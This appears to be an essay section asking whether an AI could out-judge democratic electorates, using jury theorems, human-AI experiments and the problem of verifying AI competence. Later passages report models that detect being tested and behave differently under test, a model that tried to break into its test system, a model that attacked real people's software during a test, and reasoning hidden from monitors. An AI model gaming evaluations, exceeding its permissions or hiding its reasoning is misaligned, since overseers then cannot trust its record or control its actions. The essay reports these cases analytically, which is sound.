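The theorem also concerns a single decision, whereas a ruler makes thousands of different kinds. An AI with a competence of 0.95 on flood defences and 0.6 on criminal sentencing would deserve nearly 15 ordinary votes on flood defences but only about two on sentencing. Someone who gave it permanent power over both would be using its skill at flood defences to justify its power over sentencing. But repeated decisions also produce a record from which a society can estimate each judge's competence, at least where it eventually learns the right answer.

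The two possible mistakes in a decision are also rarely equally bad. Suppose wrongly launching nuclear missiles would be a thousand times worse than wrongly holding back. Then the weight in favour of launching should exceed the weight against it by at least ln(1,000), or 6.91. An AI at 0.99 has a weight of only 4.60, so its recommendation to launch would not be enough even if nobody opposed it. Among people at 0.55, its supporters would have to outnumber its opponents by at least 12. Shapley and Grofman make a similar point about constitutional amendments, where a society may want to require more than a bare majority. The best judge in the country can therefore be too fallible to make some decisions alone, even if every other judge is far worse.

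Many political choices have more than two options. Shapley and Grofman suggest breaking these into a series of two-way choices, as legislatures do when they vote on amendments. A judge may also find one option easier to recognise as correct than the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their chapter on jury theorems in *The Routledge Handbook of Social Epistemology*, give the example of a trial in which guilt may be easier to detect than innocence. The same judge's votes to convict and to acquit would then deserve different weights.

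The assumption that people are better than a coin toss matters much more. Strnad makes voters right at least half the time by assuming that they know how reliable their own information is, so anyone more likely to be wrong than right can switch sides. He calls this assumption very strong. If people were independently right only 49 per cent of the time, a large electorate would almost always be wrong, and an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time would be far better than majority rule. A defender of premise 3 could argue that most people are worse than chance on questions such as wild animal suffering, but would have to show this for each kind of question, since people who judge one kind badly may judge another quite well.

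Most of the electorate's strength depends on the assumption that voters judge independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this assumption "highly problematic" even for voters who never communicate, and Sasahara and colleagues note that AI advisers are rarely independent either. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that even without perfect independence, a suitable voting rule approaches certainty in very large groups if the average correlation between voters becomes small as the group grows. But suppose that each of a country's 50 million citizens copies one of 20 newspapers, which err independently and are each right 55 per cent of the time. The country then has only 20 independent judgments, with a combined weight of 4.01, and an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time should overrule them all. If the same 50 million people judged independently, the AI's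 vote would hardly count. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to prefer an AI dictator to a large independent electorate, and premise 3 depends on how independent people's judgments are.

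## Whether human votes make the decisions more accurate

Real electorates fall somewhere between 50 million people who judge independently and 50 million who copy the same 20 newspapers. Premise 3 therefore needs a test that works no matter how often voters make the same errors.

### When human votes change the outcome

Compare a society that always follows its AI with one that also counts human votes. The two decide differently only when the votes change the outcome, and on every other question the votes leave accuracy as it was. So human votes raise accuracy only if they sometimes change the outcome and are right more often than wrong when they do. For a choice between two options,

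gain in accuracy = P(votes correct an AI mistake) − P(votes spoil a correct AI answer).

Whether human votes improve accuracy can depend on how many are needed to overrule the AI. In the earlier example, the AI has an accuracy of 0.8 and each of the three people has an accuracy of 0.7. If all three must disagree with the AI to overrule it, their votes correct a mistake on 6.9 per cent of questions and replace a correct answer with a wrong one on 2.2 per cent, so accuracy rises by 4.7 percentage points. If any two can overrule it, they correct mistakes on 15.7 per cent of questions but introduce them on 17.3 per cent, so accuracy falls by 1.6 points.

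Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a version of this test for a doctor who gets a second opinion from an AI. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor never rejects a diagnosis they agree on. The pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the doctor's overrides are right more often than wrong. The proof does not assume that the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent or that the doctor follows any particular rule.

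As the AI improves, people must be more selective about overruling it for their votes to increase accuracy. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time makes one mistake for every 99 correct answers, so people must be more than 99 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If they caught every mistake but also overruled one in 50 of its correct answers, accuracy would fall from 99 to about 98 per cent.

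### Voters who share their mistakes

Voters can make the same mistake even under a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their judgments have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts or even the same hot weather. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that other voters are wrong too.

Even a weak correlation between citizens' judgments makes a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose each citizen's judgment is the sum of a shared part, such as the effect of that month's news, and a personal part, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose also that each citizen is right 55 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.05 between any two citizens being right. Learning that one citizen was right then raises the chance that another was right only from 55 to about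 57 per cent.

In a very large electorate the personal parts cancel out, and the proportion of correct votes depends only on the shared part. This proportion averages 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across questions. It falls below half on about a third of questions, so even an unlimited electorate is right only about 67 per cent of the time. A group of 101 such citizens is already right about 66 per cent of the time, whereas 101 independent citizens would be right 84 per cent of the time.

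*Odds Law* (2026) proves that majority voting has a ceiling like this in the normal model whenever there is any positive correlation. It also shows that the vote share of a correlated group is never steadier than that of a certain number of independent voters. That number is one divided by the correlation, which here makes 20. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies teams of AI agents, gives an approximate formula for the majority's accuracy that applies equally to people:

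Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/N)).

Here p is each voter's competence, N is the effective number of voters, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. With p = 0.55 and N = 20, the formula also gives 67 per cent.

The majority's verdict therefore has a log-odds weight of about 0.72, against 4.60 for an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time. The size of the majority also carries some information, because a very misleading month of news is rarer than a slightly misleading one. But in this model the society should overrule the AI only if at least about 93 per cent of voters oppose it, which would almost never happen. The majority would be as accurate as the AI only if the correlation fell to about 0.002.

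The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration, and some electorates may do better. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed in 1992 that negative correlation between groups can make a majority more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed. Landlords and tenants, for example, may err in opposite directions about rent control. But if the whole country relies on the same faulty statistics, adding voters cannot correct the shared error. In the jury theorem described as most plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared facts favor the right answer, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer.

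### Voters who consult the same AI

A citizen who always votes as the AI recommends will do so whether the AI is right or wrong. The vote therefore gives no evidence about whether the AI has made a mistake, and its ideal weight is zero.

A popular majority can become redundant even when few voters copy. In the model in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. A very large group is sure to choose correctly if the probability of copying is below Δp/(Δp + 1). For a choice between two options, Δp is the probability that a voter judging alone is right minus the probability that they are wrong. If voters judging alone are right 55 per cent of the time, Δp is 0.10 and the threshold is one in eleven.

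Suppose the opinion leader is an AI and a tenth of the citizens copy it. When the AI is wrong, all the copiers are wrong and 55 per cent of the others are right, so only 49.5 per cent of the electorate is right and the majority sides with the AI. The majority also sides with the AI whenever the AI is right, so the election always produces the AI's answer.

An official could recover some of the lost information by looking at the AI's share of the vote. If exactly half the citizens copied the AI, its answer would get 77.5 per cent of the vote when it was right and 72.5 per cent when it was wrong, so the official could treat unusually weak support as a warning. But the official would need to know how many people had copied the AI, and a five-point difference would be hard to detect if shared errors moved the vote by eleven points.

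People who consult an AI also become less useful as a check on it, even if they don't copy its answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was dangerous or whether it was being deceptive. Committees of three answered some questions unaided and others with help from an AI model. On the questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while committees that had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right 20.6 per cent. A different kind of help from Google's model Gemini was associated with a similar drop, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

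The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the models got right. But a society that already follows the AI would get those questions right without the committees. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that the help caused the drop, although the pattern is what one would expect if people relied on the models' answers.

### What people could tell the AI instead

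Votes are most likely to improve accuracy when people know something that the AI does not. For example, a farmer who lives below a proposed dam site may have seen the hillside slip after heavy rain. Telling the AI about the landslip would do far more for accuracy than voting against the dam, because a ballot adds only one vote and leaves out the reason. Once told, the AI can have someone inspect the hillside and may change its recommendation.

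An AI can only ask people about an issue if it knows the issue might exist, and a campaign before a vote gives people an occasion to speak up. But a government could also provide that occasion by publishing each proposal and inviting objections. An AI might even learn things that elections miss, because it could also question people who don't vote. *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes a model in which turnout is optimal, even though some voters have below-average expertise, but the information held by nonvoters still goes unused.

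A farmer who wants a safe dam has good reason to report a landslip accurately. A farmer who wants to keep a field from flooding might invent one, but the AI can check whether it happened.

Claims about a person's own interests are harder to check, and many democrats have held that each person is the best judge of these. Suppose the better of two plans is the one that benefits more people, and it benefits 52 per cent of the country. If each person independently recognises their own interest 90 per cent of the time, about 51.6 per cent would vote for the better plan, and in a country of millions it would almost certainly win. But the AI could learn this from a survey instead of an election. If people answered honestly, there would be about a 99.9 per cent chance that most of a random sample of 10,000 would favour the better plan.

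People might not answer an AI's questions as honestly as they vote. When a ballot offers two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less, and nobody can exaggerate, because every vote counts the same. If the AI instead asks people how much a proposed dam would hurt or help them, opponents have a reason to overstate the harm and supporters to overstate the benefit. The AI could avoid this by asking only which plan each person prefers and promising to follow the majority, but that would be a vote. Some people might also hesitate to tell the AI that rules them that it is wrong, so it would need something like a secret ballot.

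Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they decide, so no method simply records preferences that already exist. Ordinary polls collect quick answers to fixed questions. On the online platform Polis, people write their own statements and rate one another's, and an algorithm picks out statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. Language models can also question people about their reasons and summarise what thousands of them wrote. Revel and Pénigaud think these tools could help a society understand itself, but warn against using their results to make binding decisions, which is how an AI decider would use them. No society has an AI decider yet, so nobody knows how honestly people would answer its questions.

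*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* considers the "best judge" principle, that people are the best judges of their own interests, too controversial to rely on. It proposes instead that people should take part in deliberation about their interests, which an AI could allow without giving anyone a vote. It also argues that taking the vote from some people for incompetence lowers their standing in public debate, so others learn less from them. Rule by an AI would avoid part of this problem, because everyone would lose the vote and no group would rank below another.

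The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends large electorates and assemblies on different grounds. According to the same article, she argues that experts may share blind spots and that including more people is the easiest way to bring in different ways of thinking. Her argument relies on the "Diversity-Trumps-Ability" theorem, which concerns problem-solvers who take turns improving a proposal, each starting where the last one got stuck. A person of modest ability can help if they see an improvement that abler people have missed.

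There is some evidence that people could make an AI's decisions more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two leading models' errors correlated with each other (0.60). But Landemore's argument supports having many contributors, who need not be voters. Someone can suggest a better site for a dam, and the AI can judge the suggestion on its merits even if the person's reason for making it was selfish.

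Asking people for information helps only if the AI uses their answers well. The reasoning that led an AI to conclude wrongly that a hillside is stable may also lead it to dismiss a farmer's report that the ground is moving. A vote counts even if the AI finds it unconvincing, so votes could correct mistakes that testimony could not. Experiments can help show whether votes would correct more decisions than they spoiled.

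### Experiments on people and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

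In one research team's experiments, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and accuracy fell from 73 per cent for the AI alone to 69 per cent when people were involved. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI in more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

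The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed in 2026 show the same pattern. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The table adds these studies to the hotel and bird results. The combination of people and AI beat the better of the two only in the rows where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

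| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

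In the knee study, radiologists failed the changed-outcome test. They kept their own diagnosis against the AI's 440 times, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Campagner and colleagues' figures show that in the four studies where the combination did worse than the AI, clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements, so they corrected the AI too readily. This suggests nearly the opposite of the "dominance trap", their name for this kind of failure, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an earlier study in which radiologists also gave an AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own when it was not.

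People might do better if they judged before seeing the AI's answer and did not have to decide how far to trust it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. One person and an AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

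The method worked because people rarely accept good advice that contradicts them. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person's first judgment, the person adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with it 71 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, even though they had never seen it. So some of the same cases were hard for both people and the AI.

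Separate judgments did not always beat the AI alone, and if the AI were much stronger, they would do much worse than it. The tiebreaker method is in effect a majority vote among two people and one AI. If each person is right 55 per cent of the time and the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 79 per cent of the time, by the formula that Berger and colleagues give for independent judges.

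Another approach is to let people decide only the questions the AI is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The AI alone was right on 68.9 per cent of the test questions, and majorities of ordinary people were right on 49.9 per cent. The best combination of the two reached 69.3 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor indicator of which ones. The participants were not experts, who might have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

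Shi and colleagues chose subjects on which AI models still made many errors, which left more room for human votes to improve accuracy. Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent of their questions and unaided committees on 62.5 per cent. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time. But across 260 combinations of datasets, models and measures of confidence, even the best method of choosing between committee and model averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

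Xu and colleagues report that in 2025 Jain and colleagues found a combination of people and AI that checked facts better than either did alone. In that work, people relied on the AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence without its verdict. This result favours using AI to inform voters over using it to recommend votes.

None of these experiments involved an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time, and people would need much better judgment to improve on such an AI by overruling it. The unaided committees in Shi and colleagues' study were right on 37 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on about 24 per cent of those it got right. If committees like these could overrule the AI whenever they disagreed with it, the rate at which they corrected its mistakes would be only about one and a half times the rate at which they spoiled its correct answers.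 With an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time, that ratio would have to exceed 99 for overruling to improve accuracy. A large electorate would be less erratic than a committee of three, but it would still make whatever mistakes its members shared.

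## How anyone could know that the AI is the best judge

Calculations about an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time assume that figure. Premise 4 is that people can know how good the AI is before they hand over power, but whether they can depends on the question. People can check a judge's record on scored questions, where the right answer later becomes known, such as whether a river will flood this spring. On unscored questions, such as whether a country should spend more on its old people or its children, the right answer never becomes known, or people dispute what it is.

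### How many right answers are enough

Suppose a society wants to be 95 per cent confident that an AI's competence is at least 0.99. It asks the AI a series of scored questions on which the AI's errors are independent. An AI with a competence of exactly 0.99 has a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of getting two questions right, and a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting n right in a row. A less competent AI has a smaller chance. The series must therefore be long enough that an AI at 0.99 would get through it by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

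0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The AI has to answer 299 questions without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is right at least 99 per cent of the time. If it makes one mistake, the society needs 473 questions to be equally confident, and if it makes two, 628. Showing that the AI is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time takes 2,995 questions without a mistake, and 99.99 per cent takes 29,956.

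The 95 per cent is the chance that the test rejects an AI that is right just under 99 per cent of the time, not the chance that an AI that passes is good enough. If 20 such systems took the test and erred independently, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed. A society that tested many systems and chose the one with the perfect score might have chosen the luckiest. Even a very good AI, one that was right 99.9 per cent of the time, would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

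Showing that the AI is better than people takes much less evidence. When there are two options, only disagreements between the AI and the people can show which is the better judge, because exactly one of them is then right. If the AI were no better than the people, it would be right in at most half of these disagreements on average, so its chance of being right in five in a row would be at most about 3 per cent. Being right five times in a row would therefore be fairly good evidence for premise 2, but it would not show how much better the AI is, which premise 3 depends on.

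The cases must also be independent. Suppose an AI makes 20 forecasts for each of 15 storms, or 300 in total. A system that misreads a storm on Monday will probably misread it on Tuesday too. If the correlation between forecasts of the same storm were 0.5, the 300 forecasts would provide only about as much information as 29 independent ones.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is close to an ideal case for premise 4, because a storm's path becomes known within days and analysts can compare it with every forecaster's prediction. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports such a comparison by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storms' tracks better than any other publicly available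 model, and better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. It had also beaten the official forecasts at most time ranges the year before.

In early October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm proves little, but this result fits the model's record over two seasons.

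The record is detailed enough to show where the AI is not the best judge. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast in predicting storm strength, and an aid that blends the best models and corrects their biases did better than either. An AI model from the European Centre, which had been very good at predicting tracks in 2025, predicted strength less accurately than a forecast from historical averages would have. Its developers found the fault because they had scores, and they introduced a correction in August. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns against treating AI hurricane models as a single group.

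People still issue the official forecast, although the center has drawn on DeepMind's model since 2025. Human forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to change their predictions gradually, because officials cannot plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors, but at first its predictions also shifted much more than the official forecast. Average error does not show which forecast was more useful. It also cannot determine whether to evacuate a town, since someone still has to decide how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of deaths.

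### Why a good record might not carry over

The 299-question test works only if its questions are a fair sample of those the AI will face in office. The European model shows that a record of predicting one fact about a storm can be a very poor guide to predicting another fact about the same storm. A ruler's hardest decisions are often of a kind nobody has faced before, as in the first weeks of a new disease, so no past record includes them. Taking office can also change the questions. Once an AI decides which towns get money for flood defences, for example, towns will learn what sort of application it favours.

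Some national decisions happen too rarely to test how well an AI makes them. A country that makes one decision a year comparable to joining a currency union would need three centuries to collect 299 of them. Other countries' decisions could add to the total, but decisions by several governments responding to the same financial crisis are not independent.

Other decisions take too long to score. The effects of a pension reform may take 40 years to appear, and by then the system that recommended it will be long out of use. Examiners could ask a new AI to decide old cases, but it would probably have read how they turned out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids this problem when testing scientific judgment. It gave AI models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. For pensions, the same method would need an AI that knew nothing about the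 last 40 years, and a good result would be evidence about that AI rather than about the well-informed one that would govern.

Usually nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. If a government builds a dam and the valley prospers, the valley might have prospered more without it. Forecasters are easier to compare, because their forecasts don't change a hurricane's path and all of them can be scored against the same storm. The AI's choices can even hide its mistakes. If it refuses parole to prisoners who would not have reoffended, they stay in prison and nobody learns of the error.

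Governments can partly solve this problem with experiments. A government unsure about a training scheme for the unemployed could run it in 50 districts chosen at random and compare them with the rest. Predictions about the scheme's effects could then be scored against the results, and an AI decider could run many more such trials than governments do now. But a decision such as whether to go to war can't be tested this way, because it applies to the whole country at once.

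### AI systems that suspect a test

Even a perfect sample of test questions would be a poor guide if the AI behaved differently once in office. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests new AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. In 96 per cent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that models from Chinese companies are catching up in this respect.

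A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently. But Anthropic's audits, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its words, linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites this figure from the company's safety documentation and complains that Anthropic says little about which way the awareness pushes the model or how far.

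Two pieces of research suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, in which a task tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line added, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

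In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found instead that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved or worsened its results substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was true. Examiners therefore cannot correct for the problem by marking every score down by a fixed amount.

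Longer tests would not help either. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would pass 299 questions or 299,000, and the result would show only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Hurricane forecasting largely avoids this problem because every forecast is real. A society could likewise judge an AI only on real decisions, starting with minor ones. But an AI that could tell a test from real life could presumably also tell a parking dispute from command of the army, so its good behavior in minor decisions might not carry over to major ones.

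A good score can also come from cheating. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. A model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the system running the test. It failed and set off an alert, but a model that succeeded might have produced a perfect record.

### Whether questions about values have right answers

Most political decisions involve some questions whose answers can be scored against outcomes and some whose answers can't. If a government raises the retirement age, statisticians can eventually find out how many people worked longer and how much tax they paid, but not how much a tired 66-year-old's free time should count against a younger worker's tax bill. An AI can be competent at answering that second kind of question only if one answer really is better, as premise 1 requires.

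Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish three doubts about whether anyone could know that the AI is the best judge. There may be no truths about what people ought to do that are independent of what anyone thinks. Such truths may exist, but only relative to a frame of reference, such as a culture. Or they may exist without anyone having a reliable way to discover them.

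Each doubt weakens the case for an AI decider in a different way. If there are no such truths, it makes no sense to say that an AI is right about them 99 per cent of the time. If the truths are relative to a society's values, an AI could be very good at working out what those values imply, but it would have to learn them from the society's members. If the truths exist but nobody can reliably discover them, premise 1 would be true and premise 4 false.

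People who believe moral questions have right answers can point out that some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture prisoners for fun, seem about as certain as anything else. People who stopped defending slavery thought they had been wrong, not that their tastes had changed. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, adds that people know many things they can never check. For example, stars that have moved beyond the visible universe presumably still exist. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a question has no answer unless the answer can be checked, but it does not show that moral questions have answers.

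The main evidence on the other side is that reasonable people who share all the relevant facts still disagree about which considerations matter and how much. Steingrüber and Baum take this as a reason to be uncertain, which seems right, since people also disagree about questions that do have answers.

Premise 1 is therefore probably true of some political questions and false of others. It is most plausible where almost every set of values supports the same choice, as with preventing a famine. It is least plausible for choices between different goods, such as whether a town should build a concert hall or a swimming pool, where perhaps neither is better. Letting an AI make the second kind of choice would make decisions neither more nor less accurate.

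Doubts about moral truth do not support majority rule as a way of finding right answers because, as Steingrüber and Baum note, the jury theorem also assumes an objective fact for the voters to find. If there is none, neither the AI nor the public can be more accurate, and a society needs another reason for choosing between them.

If citizens set the goals and an AI only pursued them, as Sætra suggests, people could score its answers to some questions that they cannot score now. But goals conflict, and voters who choose both lower taxes and shorter hospital queues have not said how much of one they would give up for the other.

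### Judging research proposals

The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Carrying out all the proposals would take years, and even then people might disagree about what had been learned, so the benchmark uses the opinions of experienced researchers as the right answers.

To get good opinions, Baig and colleagues had researchers score AI-written proposals from one to five, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then kept only the judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the chosen answer only 77 per cent of the time, even on these pairs. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time.

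With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by ten percentage points. More fundamentally, the benchmark measures agreement with the experts, so a better judge can score lower. Suppose the experts' answers were correct for 70 per cent of the pairs. An AI that always picked the better proposal would agree with them 70 per cent of the time. A human researcher who shared some of their mistakes might agree 77 per cent of the time, and so score higher than the AI.

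But this could not explain a score near 50 per cent if the experts' answers are usually correct, because even a superb judge would agree with them more often than not. If the model and the experts err independently, a score near chance means either that the model is guessing or that the experts' answers are no better than guesses. TASTE can therefore detect a poor judge if the experts are fairly good, but it can never show that an AI is better than they are.

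### Kogelmann's argument that nobody can find the competent

Philosophers faced this problem with human rulers long before anyone proposed an AI ruler. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocracy is impossible because nobody can identify the people who ought to rule. He starts from a comparison by Jason Brennan, a philosopher who supports epistocracy. Brennan thinks that just as a defendant has a right to a jury that is not ignorant, irrational, mentally impaired, immoral or corrupt, citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

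Kogelmann concludes that a competent voter must reason well, follow current events, know some social science, know which policies are morally permissible, and be motivated to vote accordingly. Motivation matters because people can know that racial segregation is wrong and still vote for it out of prejudice.

An exam can test the first three. It can also test whether people reason well about ethics, which Kogelmann accepts as a reasonable sign of moral knowledge. But it cannot test their motives, because a selfish candidate will also claim to want justice. Officials might instead look for a trait that usually goes with good motives, such as volunteering. But once volunteering earns people a vote, those who merely want political influence will volunteer too, and it will stop being a sign of good motives.

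For an AI, the exam is even weaker evidence. A model that has read a lot of moral philosophy can write an excellent answer on ethics, whatever it would do in practice. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often went ahead with attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Kogelmann worries about this gap between moral knowledge and moral motivation.

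Examiners can test an AI's motives in ways they can't test a voter's. They can copy the AI and put it through the same temptation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and they can look at its internal activity while it decides. So Kogelmann's claim that motives cannot be tested is too strong for AI systems. But these methods are less useful if the AI can tell that the temptation is staged.

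Kogelmann's argument about signs of good motives applies with more force to an AI, because a developer can train it on thousands of practice versions of a test until it passes, while a person has to give up many weekends to look public-spirited. But Kogelmann assumes that the criteria for getting a vote must be public, because citizens should know why the state has refused them one. Most people would say an AI is not owed that explanation, so examiners could publish the standard and keep the test questions secret.

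Kogelmann also discusses an objection by Piero Moraro, who thinks that people are willing to vote morally because one vote almost never decides an election, so they would vote more selfishly in a smaller electorate. Kogelmann rejects this because epistocracy would not shrink the electorate nearly enough. In one experiment, even a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the result was low enough for some otherwise selfish people to vote morally. But an AI decider always decides the result. If it has any aims of its own, a test in which nothing depended on its answers would be a poor guide to how it would rule.

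A defender of epistocracy could argue that even if an exam didn't guarantee fully competent voters, it would keep out ignorant, irrational and impaired ones, leaving only immorality and corruption to worry about. Kogelmann answers that a system with fewer kinds of fault can still fail more often, just as a car with two dangerous faults can crash more often than a car with five. The systems should be compared by how often each produces injustice, and he says nobody has enough evidence to do that.

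The same reply works against an AI that has shown only that it is clever and well informed. The reply does not show that an AI would govern worse than people do, and a society choosing between the two would not need a perfect ruler. But Kogelmann could at least assume that experts would set and mark the exam, whereas no examiner would know more than an AI that surpassed every human.

### Substitutes for an answer key

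Examiners who cannot look up the right answer can still use indirect evidence. TASTE relied on expert agreement, which is most useful for catching serious incompetence. Agreement is least useful when experts share a mistake, and correcting such mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an AI to rule.

Consistency is easier to measure. Examiners can put the same two-option question to an AI in two different wordings, and if it gives opposite answers, one of them must be wrong. An AI that contradicts itself on 10 per cent of questions gives wrong answers at least 5 per cent of the time. But an AI that never contradicts itself could have any level of competence. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is also consistent. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection might make an AI's beliefs consistent without making them true if it started from the wrong ones.

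Explanations are more useful because people can check them piece by piece. Steingrüber and Baum divide a decision into finding the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them. If an AI recommends closing a rural hospital, local people can point out that it left out the mountain road that snow blocks every winter, and they can check its figures for patients and costs. It is much harder for them to check how it weighed a longer journey for a few people against better treatment for many, which is usually what people disagree about.

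An explanation may also not be the real reason for a decision, or may be a bad one that sounds good. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for this were invalid. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, so the written reasoning need not contain the thinking that mattered. (Whether people must be able to follow a decision for it to be legitimate is a separate question.)

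Good writing makes it harder to tell whether an AI is the best judge. In *IdeaTaste*, experts reviewed research proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. The reviewers noticed the difference, but they were specialists reading about their own subject, and the public would have to notice it in every area of policy.

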